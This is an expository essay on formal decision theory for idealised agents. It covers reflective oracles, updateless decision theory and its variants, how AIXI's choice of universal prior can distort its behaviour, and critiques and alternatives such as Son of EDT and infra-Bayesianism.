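A policy-dependent environment has to find out the agent's policy. If the agent is an ordinary program, Omega's program can contain a copy and run it. But the best policy under a universal prior isn't computable, so no ordinary program can work out what such an agent would do after tails. The designer therefore has to give the environments an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program could answer alone. The agent needs the oracle too, because it has to evaluate those environments. The oracle must then answer questions about programs that consult it, and such a program can do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts.

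### Predicting a program that does the opposite

Suppose an oracle can tell whether any given program is more likely than not to output 1. A program can ask the oracle about itself, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so either answer is wrong. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that attempts to model the players of a game as ordinary computer programs fail for this kind of reason. Their remedy is an oracle that answers some questions at random.

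A question to a reflective oracle consists of a program *T*, an input σ and a threshold *p* between 0 and 1. The oracle answers yes if *T* outputs 1 on σ with probability above *p*, and no if the probability is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

For the contrary program with a threshold of 1/2, the oracle is consistent only if it answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may randomise. If the oracle answered yes 60 per cent of the time, the program would output 1 only 40 per cent of the time, and the correct answer would always be no.

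Some programs never finish, and the definition has to cover them as well. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) states it for programs that output 0 or 1. Let *O*(*T*, σ, *p*) be the probability that the oracle answers yes, and λ<sub>*T*</sub>(1 | σ) the probability that *T*, when it can consult *O*, outputs 1 on input σ. The oracle is reflective if for every *T* and σ there is a number *q* such that

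$$\lambda_T(1\,|\,\sigma)\;\le\;q\;\le\;1-\lambda_T(0\,|\,\sigma),\qquad O(T,\sigma,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p<q\\ 0 & \text{if } p>q\end{cases}$$

If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, *q* can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how the oracle divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs. A program can find *q* by asking the oracle whether *q* exceeds different thresholds. If *q* is 0.3, the answers are no for 0.5, yes for 0.25 and no for 0.375, which places *q* between 0.25 and 0.375. An agent can therefore get a definite probability for the next percept from every environment, even one whose program never produces a percept.

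The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) supplied a method. A program lists all possible questions, guesses rounded answers to the first few, and checks the guesses by running the programs those questions are about for a limited time. It then moves on to more questions, refines the rounding, and backtracks whenever its guesses cannot be extended consistently. Because a reflective oracle exists, the search eventually settles on an answer to each question. The oracle is therefore limit-computable, like the version of AIXI that performs within a small margin of the optimum.

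Other programs have more than one consistent answer. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An oracle that always answers yes is right, and so is one that always answers no, but a mixture of the two can be wrong. If the oracle answers yes a quarter of the time, the program outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so the correct answer is always no. *A Correlated Analogue of Reflective Oracles* notes that the set of reflective oracles therefore isn't convex, since a mixture of two reflective oracles need not be reflective. The definition also provides no basis for choosing one reflective oracle over another, and the choice matters a great deal when the programs are versions of the same agent.

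### One agent as many players

We can treat an updateless agent's choice of policy as a game with a separate player for each possible history of observations. Each player chooses the agent's action after its own history, and all players receive the same payoff, the expected reward of the whole policy under the prior. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own action. The best policy is a Nash equilibrium because changing a single action can't improve it, but a bad policy can be an equilibrium too.

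The standard example is a stag hunt. Suppose three players can each catch a rabbit alone or join a hunt for a stag, which succeeds only if all three take part. Each rabbit adds 1 to the common payoff and the stag adds 9.

| Players hunting the stag | Rabbits caught | Common payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 |

If all three hunt rabbits, any player that switches alone lowers the payoff from 3 to 2. Hunting rabbits is therefore an equilibrium, although it earns a third of what the stag would. *UDT1.01*, the first post in Alex Appel's ten-part 2024 series, describes Dai's first version of UDT as such a player, treating its own choice as independent of what its other selves do. If an agent updates, its selves don't even have the same goal, since each cares only about the branch it finds itself in.

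UDT1.1 avoids the bad equilibrium by comparing all eight policies and picking the one in which everyone hunts the stag. Finding the best policy becomes much harder with more players. Suppose Omega considers whether the agent would answer yes or no in several hundred situations, some after short histories and some after very long ones. Omega pays 1 for each condition that the answers satisfy, and a typical condition is "yes in situation 4, or no in situation 17, or yes in situation 90". Finding the answers that satisfy the most conditions is the MAX-3-SAT problem, which no known method solves quickly in general.

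An agent with unlimited computing power could try every combination of its selves' actions. But if those selves rely on a reflective oracle to predict one another, they can still end up hunting rabbits. If the oracle predicts that they will all hunt rabbits, each does best by hunting a rabbit, which makes the prediction true. An oracle that predicts a stag hunt is equally consistent.

Researchers have proposed a *cooperative oracle*, which would select a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for some players and worse for none. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for reaching one, generalised from two players with two moves to any finite number of players and moves. When all players share one payoff, a Pareto-optimal equilibrium must be the best policy, so such an oracle would solve the selection problem inside a single agent. But a UDT-AIXI agent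 with an unlimited lifetime has infinitely many selves, and the procedure covers only finitely many players.

### When tossing a coin costs half the reward

A reflective oracle can also harm an agent that has found two best policies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, show how an agent uses the oracle to choose between actions A and B, whose values *V*(A) and *V*(B) lie between 0 and 1. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

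$$\tfrac12\,\big[\,1+V(A)-V(B)\,\big]$$

and asks whether this is above 1/2. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes A. If the two are worth the same, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random. In an ordinary environment this does no harm, because either action is as good as the other.

But suppose an environment looks up the agent's action after the same history twice, and pays 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't. Always taking A is worth 1, and so is always taking B. The agent is indifferent between them, so the oracle may randomise. Each call to a reflective oracle uses fresh randomness, so the environment may get A the first time and B the second. If the agent takes A with probability *p*, its expected reward is

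$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

which is 1 when *p* is 0 or 1, but only 0.5 for a fair coin. In ordinary game theory, mixing two strategies that are each worth 1 gives a strategy worth 1. Here the even mixture is the worst policy available.

The mistake is to treat the two lookups as separate choices. An agent may not know which action it will take in a given situation, but it should be certain that it will take the same action whenever it is in the same situation. So it has to randomise over whole policies. It tosses its coin once to pick either "always A" or "always B", and the environment then uses the chosen policy for every lookup. The expected reward is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1, whatever *p* is.

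The same correction restores the link with game theory. If a policy is drawn once and used everywhere an environment consults it, the value of a mixture is again the average of the values of its policies. The 2026 definition of a reflective oracle does not include this correction, since it still gives every call fresh randomness.

### Storing earlier answers

A complete policy contains an action for every possible history. If histories can be arbitrarily long, drawing the whole policy in advance would probably take an infinite amount of information. The obvious alternative is to draw each action only when an environment first looks it up, and store it for later lookups. In the matching game, the first lookup might produce A. The second would then return the stored A, and the agent would get its reward of 1.

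This works as long as the environment's program finishes each turn, because it can then pass the record to the next turn. But a universal prior includes many programs that don't finish. The agent therefore queries the oracle for the next percept instead of running the program, and the oracle's answer doesn't include a record of which actions were looked up.

The agent can sometimes reconstruct the record. If the actions an environment draws on turn *t* always fit into fewer than *f*(*t*) bits, for some computable function *f*, the oracle can supply those bits, and the environment can use them on its next turn.

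No such limit exists if, on some turn, the program has a positive chance of running forever and making infinitely many lookups. For example, an environment might look up what the agent does after one toss of tails, after two, after three, and so on forever. The oracle still supplies a percept for that turn, so the game continues. On the next turn, the environment may again look up the agent's action after ten tosses of tails. Without an infinite record of the earlier lookups, the second result may differ from the first. This failure affects only some environments, but a universal prior includes all of them.

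### An oracle that draws a whole table

A different kind of oracle could avoid the need for a record by drawing a complete table at random, with one definite answer for every program. Everything would then run with that same table. The probabilities of drawing each table must be consistent, meaning that for every program *M*, the probability of drawing a table that lists 0 for *M* equals the probability that *M* outputs 0 when it runs with a table drawn this way.

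The contrary program causes no trouble here, because the overall probabilities are right even though each table is wrong about it. Half the tables list 0 for the program and half list 1, and it always outputs the opposite of what its table lists.

A distribution over tables that meets the condition for all programs at once is a fixed point, meaning that running the programs with tables drawn from it gives back the same probabilities. The standard tool for proving that such points exist is Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires, among other things, that the set of candidates be compact. Roughly, this means that every sequence of candidates has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set.

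The distributions over computable tables fail this test. If the tables are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a sequence that puts all the probability on table 1, then all of it on table 2, then all of it on table 3, and so on, never approaches any distribution. On a set like this, even an orderly rule can lack a fixed point. For example, a rule that moves each table's probability to the next table in the list always leaves table 1 with none. A distribution that this rule left unchanged would have to give zero probability to table 1, therefore to table 2, and so on for every table, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to 1.

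This shows only that Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply to computable tables. It doesn't prove that the oracle is impossible, because the oracle's consistency condition might still have a solution.

The attempt to build a UDT-AIXI along these lines also stopped at the larger set that includes uncomputable tables, on the grounds that it isn't compact in any natural sense either. That objection seems too strong, because the distributions over infinite lists of yes-or-no answers do form a compact set under the usual definition of convergence for probability distributions. The consistency condition must still be checked against the theorem's other requirements, in particular a form of continuity.

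With finitely many players and moves, the difficulty disappears. Two players with two moves each have four possible combinations, so a distribution over the combinations is four non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the set of all such distributions is compact. If a combination is drawn from the distribution and each player is given its own part, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium when no player gains by departing from that part. In the matching game, the draw would produce A for both lookups or B for both. Unlike reflective oracles, correlated equilibria form a convex set. *Finding Reflective Oracle Distributions Using a Kakutani Map* shows that, for games with a finite table of payoffs, this set also depends on the payoffs in the way Kakutani's theorem requires.

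### What the grain-of-truth results prove

Reflective oracles have worked better for agents that model one another but don't try to be updateless. A Bayesian player learns to predict its opponents if its prior gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the policies they follow. It is hard to find a large set of policies that also contains the best response to any beliefs about which policy in the set an opponent is using.

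*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose every policy in the set cooperates until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, then always defects. The best response to uncertainty about such opponents is another policy of the same kind. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a more complicated policy outside the set, in which case the players' beliefs don't include each other's actual policies. AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale.

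With a reflective oracle, the set can contain every policy that a program with access to the oracle could follow. This includes all computable policies and the best responses to a very broad range of beliefs about the set, because the oracle lets an agent calculate its best response without being more powerful than its opponents. The 2016 paper's main result is that agents using Thompson sampling converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even though they know neither the game nor each other's policies. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Agents that only maximise expected reward may not converge, because they can decide that exploring is too dangerous and never find out that they were wrong.

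According to Wyeth and colleagues, the earlier paper never properly proved the classic version of the result, where the players know the game, play it repeatedly and each maximise expected reward. They fill this gap by proving that such players eventually behave much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. They also prove that every computable game has an exact Nash equilibrium that programs with the oracle can play.

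None of these players selects a policy updatelessly. An Omega that shares the oracle can find out what the agent would do after tails, so in a sense the environment contains a predictor. But when the agent compares its options, it holds the other players' strategies fixed, including Omega's. As Wyeth and colleagues show, the environment a player faces is then independent of that player's policy. Paying after tails looks like a loss of $100, so the agent refuses, and Omega correctly predicts the refusal and pays nothing after heads. Choosing the whole policy at the start would make no difference, for the same reason it makes none for AIXI.

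### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes self-predicting agents that don't assume other players' behaviour is independent of their own. It proves that, with a suitable universal prior, these agents have a grain of truth, meaning that they give nonzero probability to how they and the other players really behave. Their predictions of themselves and each other therefore converge on what happens.

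The agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, a player treats its own choice as no evidence about what the others will do. The paper also proves that the universal prior always leads an agent to expect some correlation between its policy and its environment. But because these agents update, the correlation gives them no reason to pay Omega after tails.

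Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, studies a similar agent that plans only its next action and predicts the rest of its behaviour. Unlike joint AIXI, this agent has a reflective oracle, so its hypotheses include its own behaviour, which it can learn to predict. Planning one step at a time also makes sense for an agent that may lose control of its later actions, such as a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation can flip bits in its memory.

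The agent may trust itself too little, however. Wyeth describes an agent that swims very well and wants to reach another island, but could choose to sink once it is in the water. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, staying put 0 and drowning −100. The agent jumps in only if it thinks its probability of sinking is below 1/11. If its prior makes that probability higher, it stays on the shore and never learns that it would have swum. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough confidence in itself acts almost optimally, but later marked it as broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't normally take. He suggests that cooperative oracles might help repair the proof, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

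### Improving a policy a little at a time

Appel's series aims for updateless behaviour without a universal prior or an oracle. It starts from the claim that the search UDT1.1 requires is infeasible in general. For any policy, there is an environment that rewards the agent only if it follows exactly that policy in every circumstance. No shortcut can find the right policy in all such environments, so an algorithm has to rely on the environment being less strict.

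UDT1.01 therefore doesn't search for the best policy. It starts from some policy and asks, for each history, which small change in the agent's behaviour would most improve the expected utility of the whole. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the calculation adds up several kinds of effect:

- *Causal effects* are the ordinary effects of an action on what happens later.
- *Retrocausal effects* arise when something in the agent's past acted on a prediction of what it would do now.
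- *Acausal effects* fall on other branches, such as the payment after heads in counterfactual mugging.
- A correction, which Appel hadn't expected, covers cases where an earlier self foresaw that its later self would choose badly by overlooking the special power of early commitments.

An agent that gives enough weight to the acausal effects hands over the $100 after the coin lands tails. It also doesn't need to plan for everything in advance. Appel distinguishes observations of the environment, which an agent can prepare for, from the results of its own calculations, which are too numerous to plan for. UDT1.01 uses both kinds of information. Under certain assumptions, adding a little of UDT1.01 to any way of behaving improves it at least as much as adding a little of any other algorithm.

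A rule that makes small improvements can still get stuck in a bad equilibrium. In the stag hunt, suppose each of the three selves independently joins the hunt with probability *s*. The expected payoff is 3(1 − *s*) + 9*s*<sup>3</sup>, which falls as *s* rises from 0 to 1/3 and increases after that. An agent that starts with *s* at 0.2 and repeatedly makes small changes that raise the payoff ends up hunting rabbits, while one that starts at 0.4 ends up hunting the stag. Appel also calls the assumptions behind the optimality result concerningly strong, and reports that using a logical inductor directly to supply the algorithm's beliefs did not work.

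## Why a universal prior can stop an updateless agent from learning

Even with a suitable oracle and a way to pick the best equilibrium, the agent would still choose its policy using a universal prior, which depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. An environment that takes ten bits to describe on one machine may take fifty on another, which would give it a much lower initial weight. AIXI's defenders can reply that initial weights matter less as AIXI learns. An updateless agent never replaces its initial weights, so this defence applies to it only in some environments.

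### What AIXI learns from an arbitrary prior

Suppose AIXI's prior gives a false environment a million times the weight of the true one. The true environment assigns probability 1 to every percept that arrives, and the false one assigns 1/2. Each percept then halves the false environment's weight relative to the true one's. After 20 percepts the two weights are about equal, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. After 40, the true environment has about a million times the weight of the false one.

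*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) starts from an exact result about pure prediction. If a predictor uses Solomonoff's prior on a sequence that some program generates, its total number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Using a different universal machine changes that length by at most a constant, so the choice of machine can add only a limited number of mistakes.

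The corresponding result for AIXI, which Hutter proved in 2005, concerns expected rewards. Write *V*<sub>ν</sub><sup>π</sup>(*h*) for the reward that policy π can expect in environment ν after history *h*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If π is AIXI's own policy, μ is the true environment and *h<sub>t</sub>* is the history AIXI has lived through by cycle *t*, then with probability 1

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\;\to\;0$$

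AIXI's estimate of how well it will do therefore converges on how well it really will do, but only for the policy it follows. Its estimates for other policies may stay wrong, just as someone who has lunch at the same café every day learns how good the food is there but nothing about the café next door.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter prove a theorem that shows how much damage this gap can do. Let π be any computable policy, ξ any universal mixture and ε any number greater than 0. Then there is another universal mixture ξ′ such that, after every history *h* that is consistent with π and has *V*<sub>ξ</sub><sup>π</sup>(*h*) > ε, π(*h*) is the only optimal action under ξ′. An AIXI that uses ξ′ therefore follows π for as long as π's expected reward under the original mixture ξ stays above ε.

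The proof constructs ξ′ directly:

1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 and continues to do so forever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
2. Let ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. This is still a universal mixture, because ξ contains every computable environment and keeps some weight.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept, so no percept is evidence for one over the other. Their shares of the agent's belief stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).
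4. Following π is worth *V*<sub>ξ</sub><sup>π</sup>(*h*), which is more than ε. Any other action earns 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

If ε is 0.01, the agent thinks it has about a 99 per cent chance of going to hell if it departs from π, so it will follow almost any policy to avoid that. Leike and Hutter give the example of a game that pays 1 for each bit the agent predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, an AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π earns 1/3 per round, while random guessing would earn 1/2. An agent that cares only about its next reward is an exception, because a threat to later rewards doesn't affect it.

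Requiring a natural universal machine might exclude such priors, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. A dogmatic machine can still pass this test. For ε = 0.01, it needs only seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The program that lets the ordinary machine imitate the dogmatic one consists mainly of a description of π, which is short if π is something like "do nothing". The choice of standard machine is also arbitrary.

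A dogmatic agent can at least recover. If it departs from π once, by accident or because somebody makes it, and doesn't end up in hell, it drops ν and starts to behave like an ordinary AIXI.

### Environments the agent has already ruled out

In environments that react only to the agent's actions, an updateless AIXI behaves just like AIXI, so it learns whatever AIXI learns.

This changes once the prior includes policy-dependent environments. The following example has two environments, with rewards from 0 to 1. The true environment, which takes 100 bits to describe, shows the agent an observation *o* and rewards the action *g*. The other, the decoy, takes 60 bits. It never shows *o*, but it rewards the agent if its policy would choose *b* on seeing *o*.

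| Environment | Prior weight | Does the agent see *o*? | Reward if the policy answers *g* | Reward if the policy answers *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2<sup>−100</sup> | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Decoy | 2<sup>−60</sup> | Never | 0 | 1 |

An agent that updates, as AIXI does, rules out the decoy once it sees *o* and plays *g*. The updateless agent still compares policies using the prior, under which answering *g* is worth 2<sup>−100</sup> and answering *b* is worth 2<sup>−60</sup>, about a trillion times as much. So it plays *b* and gets nothing, even though it can see that it isn't in the decoy.

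A universal prior contains every computable environment, so it also contains opposites of the decoy, which never show *o* and reward the answer *g*. If one of these has weight *w*, answering *g* is worth 2<sup>−100</sup> + *w*. If *w* is clearly larger than 2<sup>−60</sup>, the agent plays *g*, but it would have done so even if the true environment had rewarded *b*. The true environment decides the matter only if *w* and 2<sup>−60</sup> differ by less than 2<sup>−100</sup>, or one part in 2<sup>40</sup>. In a full universal prior, the weight on each side is a sum over infinitely many programs. A single program shorter than 100 bits on one side, with no counterpart on the other, is enough to outweigh the true environment.

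These numbers are invented, and nobody has calculated which way the sum comes out for any real universal machine. The example shows only that ruled-out environments can outweigh the true one. An agent with a dogmatic prior acts on a false belief that it has never tested, so a test can correct the belief. More observations won't help the updateless agent, because it has already made the relevant one and doesn't use observations to change its weights.

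Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) contains a very similar case. An agent initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they reward an agent whose policy is to choose as an updating agent would. If their reward is worth more than Omega's game, the agent refuses to pay Omega on Earth, much as an agent that took No-mega seriously would. Demski concludes that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably not learn, even though agents need broad priors in order to learn. Lizard World has half the prior, while the decoy has a weight of less than one in a billion billion. The decoy can still control the agent's choices because a ruled-out world only has to be more probable under the prior than the world the agent is in.

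In a comment on his post, Demski points out that the lizards could reward behaviour on Earth without describing Earth, by rewarding behaviour in a great many worlds at once. This would keep their description short, which matters because every extra bit halves their weight. If there is a limit on how much reward they can give, spreading it across worlds leaves less for each one, which is reassuring. But they could also reward only those agents that refuse Omega in every world, and then a single lapse on Earth would lose the agent the whole reward.

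### Is the prior at fault?

In a LessWrong discussion of Leike and Hutter's theorem, Wei Dai argued that one could construct similar examples for UDT, so the problem must lie in what UDT and AIXI have in common rather than in AIXI's design. Being universal isn't enough to make a prior good for decision-making, and we still have to find the right one.

Kosoy disagreed that there is a single correct prior. She proposed a learning phase in which a human operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try various actions, so that it finds out it isn't in hell. She expected agents with different universal priors to reach the same conclusions given enough time, though this would take extremely long with a ridiculous prior.

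Dai asked how the operator would know when to stop. An agent might give a large weight to an environment exactly like our universe, except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun. No safe training could remove that belief. An agent with a good prior will explore sensibly without being forced to, and forcing the agent to explore may not help enough if its prior is bad. He also objected to agents that explore at a fixed rate regardless of what they believe. Suppose an experiment would decide between two theories of physics, but would destroy the universe if the first were true. The decision to run it has to depend on how probable the first theory is.

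Dai is right that no amount of exploration makes up for a sufficiently bad prior, but an updateless agent needs a better prior than AIXI does. A learning phase would remove the dogmatic prior's hell, but it wouldn't help with the decoy unless the agent were allowed to update on what it learned.

The same disagreement came up again in the comments on Demski's post, where Dai observed that a Bayesian agent might go through life without eating apples because its prior gives a high probability to a god who rewards this after death. He didn't see how that differed in principle from refusing Omega to please the lizards, and he thought a reasonable prior would give such beings little weight anyway. Demski answered that an updateless agent has both problems, and that the lizards are harder to deal with than the god. The example above suggests why. If the agent has something of moderate value to gain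 on Earth, it can ignore the god as long as its prior gives the god little weight. To ignore the lizards, it has to give them little weight compared with the prior weight of its actual situation, which may be tiny.

### Wyeth's criticism

Cole Wyeth thinks the problem goes beyond the choice of prior. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (March 2025), he traces UDT back to the arguments for Bayesian reasoning, most of which are about consistency. The bookmaker's test described earlier requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent at any one time, and updating keeps its later beliefs consistent with its earlier ones. UDT extends this consistency requirement to actions by having the agent keep every commitment it would once have wanted to make.

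But consistent beliefs can be wrong, and Wyeth regards a prior that captures nothing about reality as a mistaken set of beliefs. He doesn't worry much about this in agents that update, because he expects reasonable priors to agree in practice once there is enough evidence. Updatelessness removes that protection. The further back the agent goes for its beliefs, the less it knew, and a strict version of UDT would go back to before the agent existed. Logical updatelessness is worse still, because a false mathematical belief the agent once held could make it follow a stupid strategy forever.

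Some people find it natural to look for an agent that does best on average over all mathematically possible worlds, perhaps because they think all those worlds exist. Wyeth sees no good reason to believe in such a multiverse. Even if it does exist, he expects agents that care about all of it to lose out in our universe to agents that care only about this one.

In a second post, Wyeth takes the position of someone about to build an agent, who lives in one particular world and wants the agent to succeed there. An updateless agent with a universal prior may spend resources on worlds its designers already know are not real, which Wyeth compares to paying a tax. He thinks agents that stop updating too soon will probably never become powerful. If one did, through a lucky prior, he would count that as a failure too, because it would keep diverting resources from our world to unreal ones, whatever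 it learned. So a designer should want the agent to keep updating at least until it knows as much as the designer does.

Wyeth accepts that a capable agent will want to bind its future decisions, but he denies that it has any reason to undo the updates it has already made. He advises a person who wants to adopt UDT to start from recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know at that moment. He also grants that an agent built his way may want to rewrite itself, and suggests either making it unable to do so until it is intelligent enough or giving it a prior that makes it wary of rewriting itself.

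Wyeth's argument fits the earlier case of the programmers who already know that the coin landed tails when they switch on their agent. A defender of UDT could object that Wyeth has chosen a test that UDT is bound to fail, because paying always looks like a loss in the world where the coin landed tails. That objection is fair for a single coin toss but weaker for the decoy, since almost nobody who wants an agent to pay Omega also wants it to act to suit a world merely because that world has a short description.

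His claim that prematurely updateless agents won't become powerful is plausible, but he doesn't prove it. "Success in the actual environment" is also hard to define exactly, because a designer doesn't fully know the actual environment and needs an agent that would succeed in many. One possible standard is that the agent's expected reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best possible in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no agent can meet this standard. They also defined a weaker one, which requires only that the long-run average of the shortfall go to zero. An agent can meet the weaker standard for some ways of discounting future rewards.

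Leike and Hutter explain that even the weaker standard has drawbacks. The only agent they know of that meets it for all computable environments has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be disastrous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, meaning a situation with low rewards and no way out, because no agent could do better from there. AIXI doesn't meet even the weaker standard, so Wyeth can't use it to argue that AIXI succeeds where UDT-AIXI fails. But he can say that AIXI's expectations about its own policy become accurate and then guide its actions, while an updateless agent may act against everything it has learned.

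### Looking for a safer prior

UDT could avoid Wyeth's criticism with the right prior. He suggests one under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent has become intelligent, but he doesn't know how to construct it. In the decoy example, such a prior would have to balance the environments that reward *b* against those that reward *g* to within 2<sup>−100</sup>, or else give all of them together less weight than that.

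Demski considers limiting how much the rewards in one branch can depend on behaviour in another. If each connection lasts for only a limited time, the agent eventually becomes free to act on what it has learned. He compares this to assuming that an environment contains no traps. Researchers who study learning often make that assumption, although they know that real environments contain traps. An imaginary critic in his post objects that nothing in reality rules out Lizard World, so an agent with this prior would be deluding itself. Demski concedes that reality doesn't rule it out.

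Demski also suggests that the agent's hypotheses could bargain with one another instead of having fixed weights. A world that makes demands on the agent's behaviour in every other world might then count as greedy and get very little. But bargaining requires each side to gain something. The branch where the coin landed tails gets nothing from Omega, so bargaining over that one game wouldn't lead the agent to pay. Demski has to imagine the payment as part of a larger deal between hypotheses, which he admits he hasn't worked out.

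His main argument for changing the agent instead of the prior is that we don't know our own prior well enough to write it down. Suppose researchers have narrowed it down to two candidates, and an AI that used the wrong one, or even an equal mixture of the two, would cause a catastrophe. The AI will be able to work out which is right, and the researchers would surely want it to update on that discovery. Open-minded updatelessness is based on a similar idea. Soto objected in the comments that this update isn't safe in general either, because other agents could punish an agent for revising its prior, as they could for anything else.

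### An evidential agent that rewrites itself

Wyeth's preferred alternative is to start with an ordinary evidential agent, let it update, and let it decide when to bind itself. At each point, the agent considers what policy would be best given everything it currently knows, and it can rewrite its program to follow that policy from then on. LessWrong users call the result Son of EDT. Wyeth considers it roughly equivalent to the policy-evidential agents that Everitt and colleagues studied.

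Son of EDT does well in Newcomb's problem and similar cases if it anticipates them, and Wyeth thinks no one can reasonably ask for more. Like the evidential agent discussed earlier, it commits to paying Omega only if it hears about the game before it learns that the coin fell tails. It should therefore differ from an updateless agent mainly in cases that were already under way when it was created.

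Whether it avoids the decoy depends on when it can first rewrite itself. If it can do so only after seeing *o*, it has already ruled out the decoy and plays *g*. If it can do so from the start, it compares the two policies by its initial beliefs, finds that answering *b* is worth a trillion times as much, and binds itself to answering *b*. Wyeth admits that an agent that can modify itself from the start will inherit many of UDT's problems, unless it has the kind of cautious prior that nobody has found.

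He offers two reasons to think this is less serious than it looks. First, an agent may have to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should rewrite itself, and it can use whatever it has proved by then, whereas a logically updateless agent has to ignore it. Second, any newly created agent that can alter its own program is in danger, whatever its decision theory, so its designer should keep the ability to reverse the changes and start again.

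Another weakness is that Son of EDT isn't really a decision theory. Evidential agents don't approve of their own future decisions, so this one might keep modifying itself in increasingly strange ways and end up with a policy that nobody can understand. Wyeth calls the scheme ramshackle. He suspects the outcome could still be analysed for particular problems, and he is prepared to accept that there may be no tidy general theory.

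It probably wouldn't turn into an updateless agent in the usual sense either. One commenter on Demski's post argued that a decision made in advance is evidence for different things than the same decision made later. Suppose a programmer decides what an AI should do in a thousand years. Her decision is probably correlated with what other humans would decide in her place. If the AI decides for itself when the time comes, its decision will probably be correlated with those of other superintelligent systems. An evidential agent counts these correlations as reasons, so the programmer and the AI may prefer different actions even if they have the same goals and the same prior. Demski replied that a theorem about self-trust will always need some assumption to exclude such cases. The commenter agreed that an assumption would exclude them, but didn't think people should rely on it in practice.

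### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is the most ambitious attempt to combine updateless behaviour with guarantees about learning. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, introduces it as a response to two difficulties: the true environment may not be among those the agent can consider, and it may simulate the agent's later actions and treat the agent better or worse because of them.

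The earlier counterfactual mugging example had a single set of environments. An agent with several hypotheses has one set for each. It finds a policy's worst case in each set, averages these using the hypotheses' prior weights, and picks the policy with the highest average. A hypothesis might be that every second bit of a sequence is 0, with no restriction on the others. If the true sequence obeys this rule, an agent that predicts bits can learn the rule and be sure of getting at least half the bits right, even if the sequence itself isn't in its prior.

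Under the learning guarantees, if the true environment belongs to one of the sets, then in the long run the agent gets on average at least what it could have secured by knowing from the start which set that was. This holds only if the sets meet certain conditions. When she wrote about this, Kosoy considered it fairly clear that the absence of traps is sufficient, but she acknowledged that the general conditions still needed work. The simplest case has finitely many hypotheses and time divided into separate episodes, with nothing carried over from one to the next, so an early mistake costs the agent at most one episode. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so an agent may satisfy it and still miss rewards that a less cautious agent would have collected.

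The infinite imaginary reward for contradicting Omega's prediction can rule out wrong predictions only if the agent also has some chance of contradicting them. In counterfactual mugging it has that chance, because the coin lands tails half the time.

The decoy never shows *o*, so the agent can't contradict a prediction about what it would do on seeing *o*. In the decoy's set, one environment predicts *b* and gives a reward of 1, and another predicts *g* and gives a reward of 0. The agent never collects the infinite reward in either, so its worst case is 0 whatever its policy. The decoy therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer *b*, and the agent plays *g*.

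This protection disappears if the decoy shows *o* very occasionally, say with probability 2<sup>−50</sup>. An agent whose policy is to answer *b* now has a small chance of contradicting the prediction "*g*", and a small chance of an infinite reward is still infinitely valuable. The environment that predicts *g* is therefore no longer the worst case for that policy. Answering *b* is worth about 1 in the decoy and answering *g* is worth 0, so the decoy's larger weight again leads the agent to play *b*. An agent that updated on seeing *o* would give the true environment a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup> and the decoy 2<sup>−110</sup>, so it would be about 99.9 per cent sure that *g* was right.

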